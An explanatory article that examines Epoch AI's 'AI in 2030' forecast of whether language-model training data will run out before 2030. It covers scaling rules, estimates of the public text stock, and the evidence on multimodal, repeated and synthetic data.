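# Epoch AI's "AI in 2030": will training data run out before 2030?

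## What does "AI in 2030" say about training data?

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report of about a hundred pages published in September 2025, forecasts how artificial intelligence will develop up to the end of the decade. It estimates how much computing power, money, electricity and training data developers would need if they kept enlarging their AI systems at the pace they have kept since 2010, and what the resulting systems could do for science. One chapter covers data. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, most of which people wrote and put on the internet, and developers' demand for such text has been growing much faster than the supply. Epoch AI judges that developers may use up the public text before 2030 but are unlikely to run short of data, because images, video, audio and AI-generated material can fill the gap.

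Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that compiles statistics on AI and uses them to make forecasts. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine-learning models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, commissioned the 2030 report, which opens with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily DeepMind's. DeepMind has a stake in the answer, since it is one of the companies that would do the scaling. Epoch AI's *Funders* page also lists OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic as past clients and discloses that the organisation holds some semiconductor and AI stocks. The page also lists full editorial independence among the things Epoch AI looks for before taking on a partner, and most of the organisation's money comes from grants and donations. Sceptical readers can check the argument about data directly, because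 it is only a few pages long and relies on a handful of numbers.

### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which average about 0.8 of an English word each. Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters. In the first and broadest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human-made data. Later stages, called post-training, make the model useful. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used across all these stages, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

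Two rules of thumb tie these quantities together. The first gives the cost of a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, the hardware performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and roughly four more to work out how the parameters should change.

The second rule covers how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, to find the split that gave the best model at each level of compute. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a model with twice the parameters should be trained on twice the tokens. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter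 model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It beat Gopher, an earlier model trained with the same compute but with four times the parameters and far less data. Twenty tokens per parameter has been the usual ratio for compute-optimal training ever since.

The recipe has held up under a good deal of checking. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts behind the original analysis were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They refitted the data under three readings of those counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. The ratio is still only a rule of thumb. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, mentions a finding that the best ratio is lower when the data is of higher quality, so a developer with better text may need less of it.

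Developers also break the rule on purpose by overtraining, which means using more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. This yields a smaller model that is cheaper to run once millions of people are using it. In Epoch AI's table of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, its smaller Llama 3-70B on 214, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 554. Overtraining is therefore common practice, and it greatly increases the demand for data.

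### Why the forecast needs so much data

Epoch AI projects that the largest training run will reach about 10^29 FLOP by 2030 if training compute keeps growing 4-5x a year. The trend has held since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows compute for frontier language models growing 5x a year since 2020. *AI in 2030* describes 10^29 FLOP as 1,000 times the compute of the leading models at the time, but it is closer to 200 times the compute of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and calls the largest known run.

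Combining the two rules gives C ≈ 120 × N² at 20 tokens per parameter, so both the model and its dataset grow with the square root of compute. A compute-optimal run of 10^29 FLOP would need a model of about 29 trillion parameters and about 580 trillion tokens. With 5x overtraining (100 tokens per parameter), a run with the same compute would need about 1,300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates the whole stock of public human-written text at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. There might be just enough text for the compute-optimal run if the stock is near the high end of that range and a single developer could get most of it, but the overtrained run would need more than even the high estimate.

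Actual datasets have grown faster than the square-root rule requires. Compute growth of 4-5x a year calls for data growth of 2-2.2x, and the report finds that the datasets of frontier language models grew 2.7x a year. The gap is roughly what one would expect if developers were overtraining more and more. (A separate dataset page from Epoch AI gives 3.7x a year for language models, but its table goes back to 2010 and includes many small research models.)

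Epoch AI still treats compute as the bottleneck on further scaling, because it expects public text and other media to last at least a few more years and because newer training methods use compute to generate data.

### The argument of the data chapter

The data chapter of "AI in 2030" starts by conceding that human text may run out, but Epoch AI is not quite consistent about when. The report's overview of the scaling chapters says public text will "plausibly" be exhausted before 2027. The data chapter says frontier training runs could use the entire stock before 2030, especially if developers overtrain. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, the web summary that accompanied the report, says there is enough text to keep scaling "to at least 2027". Read literally, the web summary conflicts with the overview.

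Epoch AI's estimates from 2022 and 2024 put the stock of training data in a wide range, from about 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. By Epoch AI's count, Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025, used about 36 trillion tokens. A dataset of that size growing 2.7x a year would pass 100 trillion tokens in spring 2026 and 1,000 trillion in the second half of 2028, so any date for when the data runs out is rough.

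Developers also train models on multimodal data, meaning images, video and audio, alongside text. Epoch AI estimated that this data could enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, enough for pretraining datasets to keep growing until 2030. It acknowledged that converting images to tokens depends on assumptions about how to divide them up. Its more serious reservation was that models were still worse with images than with text, failing visual questions simpler than the written ones they could answer. Epoch AI therefore expected labs to use much more multimodal data in the near term but was unsure whether they would continue after that.

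The other source is synthetic data, which AI models produce themselves, and "AI in 2030" relies on it more. The case for it is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. On a verifiable task, such as a programming problem with tests, a model can make many attempts and software can discard the failures. Where no automatic check exists, another model may be able to judge the answers. In a footnote, "AI in 2030" raises the concern that a model can only generate what it has in some sense already learned, and cites early evidence for it. The footnote also responds that the generating process can draw on more than the model's own habits.

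"AI in 2030" counts reinforcement learning as a form of synthetic data rather than a third source. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. Developers use it to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The report classes it as synthetic data because the model's attempts are the data. Its example is the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, where a small set of human-made problems led to a vastly larger body of generated text. The argument therefore includes two substitutes for human text, and the stronger one, synthetic data, is credible in large part because of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI writes in its web summary that the usefulness of synthetic data is "better-established after the invention of reasoning models". If reinforcement learning turned out to help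 only with code and mathematics, the case for synthetic data would be much weaker, and the report offers no separate third option.

Synthetic data also takes more compute per token than the first rule suggests, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them, and the developer may have to simulate an environment and run a judge as well. Since the forecast counts post-training toward training compute, the total could reach 10^29 FLOP on schedule even if pretraining on human text had stopped growing years earlier.

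Epoch AI concludes from this that there will be enough data to scale to 2030 as long as "either multimodal data or synthetic data proves tractable and worthwhile". This is a sensible argument under uncertainty, because the conclusion still holds if one of the two sources fails. How much the second source strengthens the conclusion depends on whether both could fail together, which "AI in 2030" does not discuss. They might, because both would disappoint if models chiefly gain from human text a broad knowledge of the world that neither video nor solved programming problems can supply.

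### How firm the judgement is

Epoch AI states its view most confidently in the chapter's heading, "Data won't run out by 2030, although human-generated text might". In the overview of the scaling chapters, it says developers are "unlikely" to run out. In the executive summary, it says finding the data "may be challenging" but the difficulty "should be surmountable". It is more cautious still in the web summary, where it calls a data bottleneck "difficult to fully rule out". In a newsletter from the same month, Epoch AI (2025) wrote that synthetic and multimodal data "may be needed to ease bottlenecks".

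Together, these mean roughly that training data is probably not a problem before 2030, though the chapter doesn't give a probability. The heading on its own is a stronger claim than the chapter makes.

Epoch AI still regarded the question of training data as open. In a January 2026 review of its year's work, Epoch AI (2026) again called the bottlenecks it had examined "likely to be surmountable". But it also listed studies it was ready to begin if someone funded them, including a three-month study of whether a scarcity of training data was likely to become a binding constraint. That study would cover synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

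### Enough data, or data as good as text?

The claim that there will be enough data to make use of the compute is easy to confuse with the claim that this data will improve models' capabilities as much as human text did. The first claim is nearly trivial without the second, because a model can keep generating text, and training on gibberish takes as much compute as training on the same amount of good writing.

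"AI in 2030" makes the first claim conditional on the second. The word "worthwhile" expresses this condition, and the passage on multimodal data explains that training on it would have to bring "commensurate improvements in valuable AI capabilities". For synthetic data, the report says only that progress so far is encouraging and that it is uncertain how broad and lasting the benefits will be. The report's view was reasonable in September 2025, but it depends on the condition being met, and most of the disagreement about whether data will run out is about whether training on these kinds of data will improve capabilities enough.

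If the substitutes for scarce training data were poor, developers would see each new training run improve their models less than the last, rather than suddenly run out of tokens. At some point they would stop paying for larger runs. "AI in 2030" names investment as the largest uncertainty in its compute forecast, and investors will pay for bigger runs only while those runs produce better models. To outsiders, a data shortage could therefore easily look like a loss of confidence among investors.

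The report's forecast about specialist data also assumes that some tokens are worth far more than others. Epoch AI expects three kinds of data to become more valuable for general-purpose models if scaling continues. The first is hard problems with easily checked solutions, which developers can use to generate training data. The second is material that improves a model's style and tone, though the report calls this fairly speculative. The third is material that fills gaps in valuable knowledge, such as code in programming languages with little public code. Search tools may make specialist data less valuable, because developers have less reason to train a model on information it can look up. Epoch AI says it had little empirical evidence for any of this.

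The outlook for narrower scientific models in "AI in 2030" is worse than the report's heading about data suggests. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, depended on existing databases of experimentally determined structures, and comparable data for other molecules is scarce and slow to collect. "AI in 2030" rates specialist data as a likely bottleneck for predicting how molecules behave, because collecting it requires experiments. In software engineering, data is already plentiful and developers can generate more fairly easily.

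## When might public human text run out, and how has the forecast held up?

Epoch AI has twice forecast when developers will use up public human text. In 2022 it expected the best text to last until about 2024, and in 2024 it moved the date to 2028. In both forecasts, text is used up once a single training run would need the whole usable stock. People will keep writing after that, but far too slowly to meet the demand for training data. In April 2024 Semafor reported an estimate by Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, that data on the internet was growing about 7% a year and AI training data about 200%.

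### Why the date moved

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues made the first forecast in 2022, in *Will we run out of ML data?*, which divided text by quality. They predicted that high-quality text, the kind developers usually trained on, would run out before 2026, with central estimates in 2024. Low-quality text would last until between 2030 and 2050. They also estimated an approximately 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. They got that figure by polling some of Epoch AI's staff and averaging the answers, not from the model. They called their assumptions unrealistic because the forecast left out any major improvement in how efficiently models learn from data.

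The 2022 forecast was roughly right about demand. It was based on an estimate of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and in April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training continued as before because developers had learned to use text the forecast had left out.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, give two reasons for the later date. In 2022 they had assumed that good training text was about half scraped web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated collections, and there is far more of it, so their estimate of the high-quality stock grew fivefold. Other experiments showed that a model could train on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which multiplied the effective stock by another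 two to five. Together these changes raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to 100-250 trillion, not far below the new central estimate of 300 trillion.

A thirtyfold increase in the estimated stock therefore delayed the forecast date by only four years. This is as expected, because datasets growing 2.4x a year, the rate in the 2024 paper, grow thirtyfold in just under four years. For the same reason, errors in the stock estimate change the forecast date relatively little. If the true stock were half the estimate, the date would come forward by nine or ten months.

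### How the 2024 model works

The model starts with the number of pages in Google's search index. Villalobos and colleagues chose 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web pages and looked up how many results Google reported for each. For example, if one page in a thousand contains a word and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. The method is rough, since Google's ordinary search page reported about half as many results as the programming interface they used.

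Judging by Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, the average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes about 4 bytes, so 250 billion pages hold about 440 trillion tokens. The team ran a simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each number and got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Most of this text is not worth training on. In one experiment they cite, the best model came from keeping only a tenth of a Common Crawl sample, and adding back the rest seemed no better than repeating the best tenth. They concluded that developers could use 10-40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model. They then accounted for training on the same text more than once. In the research available to them, the maximum benefit of repetition was equivalent to having 3 to 15 times the original data, but they capped it at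 5 times because anything higher would take an impractical number of passes.

For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion, and if repeated training triples their value, the total rises to the equivalent of 300 trillion. Epoch AI calls this adjusted total the effective stock. Its 90% interval is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, a range "AI in 2030" also uses. Because the effective stock counts repetition, the amount of distinct text worth using is probably closer to 100 trillion tokens.

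For demand, the team averaged two projections with equal weight. One extended the historical growth of 2.4x a year from the largest datasets of the time, which held around 10 trillion tokens. The other began with a forecast of training compute and worked out how much text a compute-optimal model would need:

D = √(20C / 6)

This is the formula for training compute with N replaced by D/20, the compute-optimal model size. The team included the second projection because limits on electricity, chips and money will eventually slow the growth of compute, which should also slow the growth of datasets.

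The median forecast is that demand catches up with the effective stock in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Overtraining brings the date forward because it uses more text for the same compute. A model overtrained by 5x needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, which is about one year's growth at these rates. Overtraining by 100x would have used up the stock by 2025. Villalobos and colleagues thought 5x was a reasonable guess after modelling how a developer would balance training costs against the cost of serving users, but their result depended heavily on how much demand rises when prices fall.

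### What a run in 2030 would need

The effective stock should grow to about 4 × 10^14 tokens (400 trillion) by 2028. By the same formula, that is enough for a compute-optimal run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The 10^29 FLOP run that "AI in 2030" projects would need nearly 6 × 10^14 tokens.

Extending the trend in dataset sizes gives a very different answer. At 2.7x a year, the growth rate in "AI in 2030", a dataset of 15 trillion tokens in 2024 becomes about 6 × 10^15 tokens in 2030, ten times what the formula requires. (At the older rate of 2.4x it would be about half that.)

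| A run of 10^29 FLOP | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 20 | 29 trillion | 580 trillion |
| 5x overtraining | 100 | 13 trillion | 1,300 trillion |
| Dataset trend of 2.7x a year | about 2,000 | 2.9 trillion | 5,800 trillion |

The whole gap comes from overtraining. Going from the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1-405B in 2024 to 10^29 FLOP multiplies compute by about 2,600, which requires about 51 times as much text under the square-root rule. Growth of 2.7x a year for six years multiplies the text by 387. The difference between those two increases explains a factor of about 7.5 in the gap, and the rest comes from Llama 3.1 already having used about a third more text than was compute-optimal. For both trends to hold until 2030, developers would have to overtrain their largest models a hundredfold.

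A developer short of text could stop overtraining, so 5,800 trillion tokens is not a requirement. Even so, 580 trillion tokens is nearly twice Epoch AI's central estimate of the effective stock.

The true requirement may also be higher, because the rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of them for each token. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guesses that about 60 tokens per active parameter is optimal for one such design. At that ratio, a 10^29 FLOP run would need 1,000 trillion tokens, the top of Epoch AI's range.

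### What the authors expected after 2028

Progress would not stop as soon as text ran out. Developers could keep the dataset fixed and enlarge the model, which Epoch AI calls undertraining. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with 300 trillion tokens, undertraining could deliver gains equivalent to scaling up compute-optimal training by as much as 100 times. Those gains would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and progress would slow for three to six years before levelling off.

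Results from two recent Chinese models suggest that larger models learn more from the same text. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion, according to *Data Story* (2026), an analysis by the data vendor Kili Technology. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) finds that V4-Pro scores significantly higher on tests of knowledge and attributes this to the larger model's greater capacity to retain its training data.

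In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues also expected other kinds of data to overcome the shortage. They considered synthetic data one of the most promising options. They also noted that AI laboratories were spending far more on compute than on data, so the laboratories had plenty of money to redirect. The team was less hopeful about paying people to write, because ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

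"AI in 2030" extends the 2024 paper's conclusion. The main change is that Epoch AI became more optimistic about substitutes for human text. In 2024 it thought the existing stock of images and video was too small to prevent a bottleneck, and that synthetic data had proved reliable only in narrow areas such as mathematics and coding.

### Text that developers cannot get

The 2024 model treats every page in Google's index as available. It filters for quality but does not subtract pages from websites that block AI companies' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) or pages whose copyright owners refuse permission. The usable stock is therefore smaller than the estimate.

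By the arithmetic above, losing half the stock would bring the date forward by less than a year, and losing three-quarters by about a year and a half. The loss could matter more if the withheld text comes mostly from newspapers and book publishers, whose writing is probably better than the average web page. But developers can often buy text they can't collect for free, so copyright may raise the richest laboratories' costs more than it limits their data. Cheddar reported in June 2024 that technology companies were already racing to secure high-quality data and sometimes paying for it.

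Private text is harder to buy. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens, together enough to delay the shortage by about a year and a half. They doubted that developers would use much of it, because training on private messages would gravely violate privacy, the writing is probably worse than web text, and competing companies control it.

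Developers also differ in how much text they can access. Common Crawl, which anyone can download, holds about 130 trillion tokens, a quarter of the estimate for Google's whole index. If 10-40% of Common Crawl is usable, a developer relying on it has only 13-52 trillion distinct tokens of good web text.

### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

The largest published datasets are already about that size. Epoch AI lists 30 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4, some of them from images, and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, both from April 2025. Qwen3's dataset was 2.4 times the size of Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens from a year earlier, matching the annual growth rate in the 2024 paper. Another year at that rate would have brought the total to about 86 trillion. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as its predecessor V3 but slightly fewer than Qwen3.

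This could be an early sign that developers of open models are running out of easily available text. It could equally mean that DeepSeek had less compute or preferred better data to more data, and one model is weak evidence. Epoch AI's list also gives 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which would be above the low end of the effective stock, but that number has no derivation, so it deserves little weight.

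Leading American laboratories rarely publish the size of their datasets, but Anthropic disclosed some information about its compute in December 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records.

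A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 18 trillion tokens under the compute-optimal rule, or about 41 trillion with 5x overtraining. To reach even 100 trillion, Anthropic would have had to use 600 tokens per parameter, thirty times the compute-optimal ratio. The pretraining datasets were probably smaller than these figures imply, because the compute total includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. Most Claude models of 2026 were therefore probably far from using up the effective stock.

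Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 32 trillion tokens if its training was compute-optimal. Other companies may also use more. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company can't see its competitors' figures and believes its own training is more efficient.

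Pretraining also shows no sign of running short of useful data. According to Radar Digital, the evaluation organisation METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A serious data shortage should have slowed that decline. But the figures don't show how much of the training text is human-written, so synthetic data may already be making up for a shortage of human text.

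The exhaustion date depends on whose training runs one counts. The stock of public human text is enough for a run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 100 times the compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If training compute keeps growing 5x a year, the largest runs would reach that size in mid-2028, as the 2024 model predicted. A developer training with 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 would reach it in late 2030 at the same growth rate. Both dates assume compute-optimal training, and overtraining by 5x would make each about a year earlier.

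Kaplan also raises the possibility that demand will stop growing. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's account of the post, algorithms are improving so fast that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. Such a developer might never use up the stock of human text, but its largest run would be far smaller than the 10^29 FLOP run that Epoch AI expects by 2030.

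## Can images, video, repetition and model-written text fill the gap?

A developer that aims for 10^29 FLOP will probably need more text than the effective stock holds. For pretraining, it could make up the difference by adding images and video, repeating the same text more often, or having AI models write new text.

### Counting images and video as tokens

"AI in 2030" says that multimodal data could enlarge the stock tenfold but doesn't show the calculation. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024), does show one. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow: electricity, chip production, data, and the unavoidable delays in passing results through a very large model.

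YouTube holds about 14 billion videos with an average length of ten minutes, and Epoch AI put all the video on the internet at about 10 trillion seconds. It put the number of images at about 10 trillion as well. Counting each image and each second of video as 22 tokens gives:

(10 trillion + 10 trillion) × 22 = 440 trillion tokens

Epoch AI rounds this to 400 trillion. The image count is probably too high, because it comes from an estimate that people take about a trillion photos a year, and many of those stay on phones.

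Epoch AI then ran a simulation that allowed for uncertainty in the data stocks, their quality and the number of passes over them. Excluding synthetic data, it estimated 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens of text and media by 2030 (a quadrillion is 1,000 trillion), enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first, but data was the most uncertain of the four constraints. The top of its FLOP range is over 3,000 times the bottom, compared with 100 times for electricity and 50 for chips.

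Reaching the top of the range requires very optimistic assumptions. Epoch AI's illustration starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each. It doubles the total by 2030, discards 80% as low quality, and counts ten passes over the rest as ten times the data. That tenfold gain is double the cap that Villalobos and colleagues had set two months earlier.

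Epoch AI became more optimistic about multimodal data between June 2024 and September 2025. In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, and thought this was too little to prevent a bottleneck. In August 2024, Epoch AI's estimate was only a quarter as large, but it thought multimodal data could plausibly triple the stock of training data. By September 2025, it estimated that multimodal data could increase the stock tenfold or more.

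Part of the change comes from asking a different question. With datasets growing 2.4x a year, the June count would postpone the shortage by about 20 months but not prevent it. "AI in 2030" asks only whether data will last until 2030. At its growth rate of 2.7x a year, a tenfold increase in data would cover two years and four months of growth.

The rest depends on how many tokens an image counts as. The table applies different values to the August 2024 counts, with 500 trillion tokens of web text as the baseline.

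| Tokens per image or second of video | Tokens added | Total stock, relative to text alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 40 trillion | 1.1x |
| 22 (Epoch AI's central guess) | 440 trillion | 1.9x |
| 50 | 1,000 trillion | 3x |
| 225 | 4,500 trillion | 10x |
| 290 (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 5,800 trillion | 13x |

The central guess of 22 tokens per image doesn't quite double the stock. Tripling it would take about 50, and a tenfold increase would take about 225, near the top of the range. Epoch AI derived the figure of 22 from an unusually compact encoder. Chameleon-34B, a multimodal model from the same period, uses 1,024 tokens for one image.

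Engineers choose how many tokens represent each picture or second of video. If they cut each picture into twice as many pieces, the stock of image tokens doubles without any new pictures. If encoders become more efficient, as Epoch AI expects, the stock shrinks. The token count is a fair guide to how much compute can be used to train on the data, but it doesn't show how much a model learns from it. Speech is the part of video most like ordinary training text, but even if people talked through all 10 trillion seconds, transcripts at three tokens a second would add only 30 trillion tokens.

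### What language models learn from images

Training on images can help a developer who is short of text only if it improves what a model can do in text. Most of the evidence for transfer shows text improving visual abilities instead. In one experiment, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) held visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of language. Every measure of visual understanding improved as the language data grew. Learning to generate images had a neutral effect on other abilities.

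In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding image-text data improves a model's performance on text tasks. They trained models on 250 billion tokens of text plus up to 75 billion tokens of image-text data. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks barely changed, except that models trained on images did better on spatial reasoning puzzles posed purely in words.

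The loss curves are slightly more encouraging. With the largest share of images, the model needed about 10% less compute on text to reach a given text loss. But it also needed image-text training equal to 27% of the original compute budget, so total compute rose by 17%. A developer with spare compute and no spare text might accept that trade. However, the image-text data includes captions and web articles, so some of the saving may come from extra text.

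Tong, Fan and Nguyen (2026) are more positive in *Beyond Language Modeling*. They find that visual and language data complement each other, and that vision needs far more data than language. This suggests that developers could usefully train on an enormous number of visual tokens, mostly to make models better at vision.

If a developer used all of a tenfold stock, nine tokens in ten would come from images and video. That is far above the share in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, which never exceeded 23%, and the 10-40% in the multimodal models that Epoch AI looked at in 2024. Transfer might improve with scale, but on present evidence images and video are a poor replacement for the general knowledge in text.

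### Repeating the same text

Epoch AI's effective stock of training data already accounts for repetition. The older research behind that adjustment assumed that each extra pass over the data helps less than the one before but never harms the model. Several studies from 2026 find that repetition does eventually harm a model, and that the harm begins sooner in large models.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, with up to 16 passes over 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens. The simplest formula they fitted is

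loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens and R the number of extra passes. The first three terms are the usual ones: a floor that no model can beat, a cost for having too small a model, and a cost for having too little data. The last is a penalty for memorising the text. It grows with each extra pass and with the size of the model relative to the data.

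The formula changes how a developer should divide compute between model size and passes over the data. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the standard rule gives a 700-million-parameter model and ten passes, while the new formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both, the larger model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7, against 20.4 for the smaller.

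Better training methods recover some of the loss. Strong weight decay, which keeps parameters small and so discourages memorisation, cut the penalty by about 70%. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second copy of each passage with random words hidden, and estimated that this was equivalent to having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are the most pessimistic. They estimated a limit on how much repeating data can help, and found that it falls as models grow. By their estimate, four passes are advisable only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained at the compute-optimal ratio. Extrapolating their formula to a 29-trillion-parameter model with 100 trillion distinct tokens implies that endless repetition is worth only about 10% more text, whereas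 Epoch AI's central estimate is that repetition roughly triples the stock. The extrapolation deserves little weight because the largest model they trained had 600 million parameters, but it shows how much of the effective stock depends on an assumption about repetition that nobody has tested at this size.

However, developers don't have to repeat all their text equally. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, an Apple study of over 2,000 training runs, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of scarce text with plentiful fresh text. Models with 101 million to 805 million parameters could then train on the scarce text 15 to 20 times before it stopped helping. This setup is closer to that of a real laboratory, which has limited good text and a lot of mediocre text. They also found that relaxing the quality filter can work better than repeating the best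 pages. After 30 billion tokens, models that drew on the top tenth of pages had a clearly lower loss than those that repeated the top hundredth.

### Having models write the text

A developer can produce synthetic text for pretraining by having a model rephrase existing documents or write new ones from scratch. When rephrasing, the model turns a document into, say, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, so most of the facts come from the original. When writing from scratch, the model produces a textbook chapter or a story from a short prompt and has to supply the facts itself.

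Rephrasing has worked better. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that, with a large data budget, models trained on a mix of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on textbook-style synthetic text was notably worse.

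Rephrasing text can help a model learn faster, which reduces the compute needed, but it only helps with a shortage of text if the final model is better than one trained on the original text any number of times. Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 16 rewrites of each document. Extrapolating from the results, they think rephrasing becomes ineffective from 7 billion parameters.

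Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They trained a 22-billion-parameter model with 10^22 FLOP on a mixture containing 32% rewritten text. It had a prediction error of 0.983 bits per byte, against 1.061 for the same model trained without rewrites. On 10 of 16 kinds of text, it also beat the model that wrote the rewrites, despite being trained with about a tenth as much compute.

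This result doesn't settle the argument, because the 22-billion-parameter model had plenty of natural text. The rewriting model had also been trained on 11 trillion tokens, including much better code than the new model's web text contained, and probably passed some of what it learned on to the new model. About a third of the average improvement came from a single source of programming languages. The error on Wikipedia articles fell by only about 1%.

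A second experiment by Roberts and colleagues is more relevant to a shortage. They trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters on only 5 billion distinct tokens of natural text. Each model's rewrites came from another model of the same size, trained on the same 5 billion tokens plus a small set of examples from a stronger model. Models trained only on repeated natural text began to get worse after about three passes. At every size, the best mixtures with rewrites beat the best result from repetition. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew.

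So rewriting can increase the most a model can learn from a fixed body of text, at least for small models. These models had 1.7 to 9 distinct tokens per parameter. A 29-trillion-parameter model with 100 trillion distinct tokens would have 3.4, which is within that range, but it would be nearly 10,000 times larger than these models.

Two other studies reached similar results. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) found that documents from a generator trained on the same corpus improved a model more than further repetition did. Its larger experiment started with 50 billion distinct tokens and trained on a trillion in total. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) focused its rewrites on material that a 400-million-parameter model had not yet learned, and got 5.2 times as many effective tokens as simple repetition.

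Newer work has also made training on synthetic text alone look more practical. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained only on synthetic text that the developers built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. These models had the highest scores for their size on a test of factual accuracy, with 10 to 140 times fewer training tokens than their competitors. But when asked about people and things outside those articles, one of them declined to answer 67% of the time, against 7% for a similar model trained on web text. Declining is better than inventing an answer, but it shows that the model lacked the broad knowledge that web text provides.

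Developers who keep training models on the output of earlier models also risk model collapse. A model's output contains fewer rare facts and unusual phrasings than the text it learned from. Each later model learns from a narrower sample and narrows it further, until the text becomes repetitive and unrealistic. According to Villalobos and colleagues, keeping human text in the mixture and making the synthetic text more varied both reduce the danger. Rephrasing partly does this already, because each rewrite starts from a human document. But the rewriting experiments cover only one generation, so they provide little evidence about what happens after five or ten. AI-written text is also spreading through the web. Roberts and colleagues used only pages from before 2023 to keep most of it out of their "natural" data.

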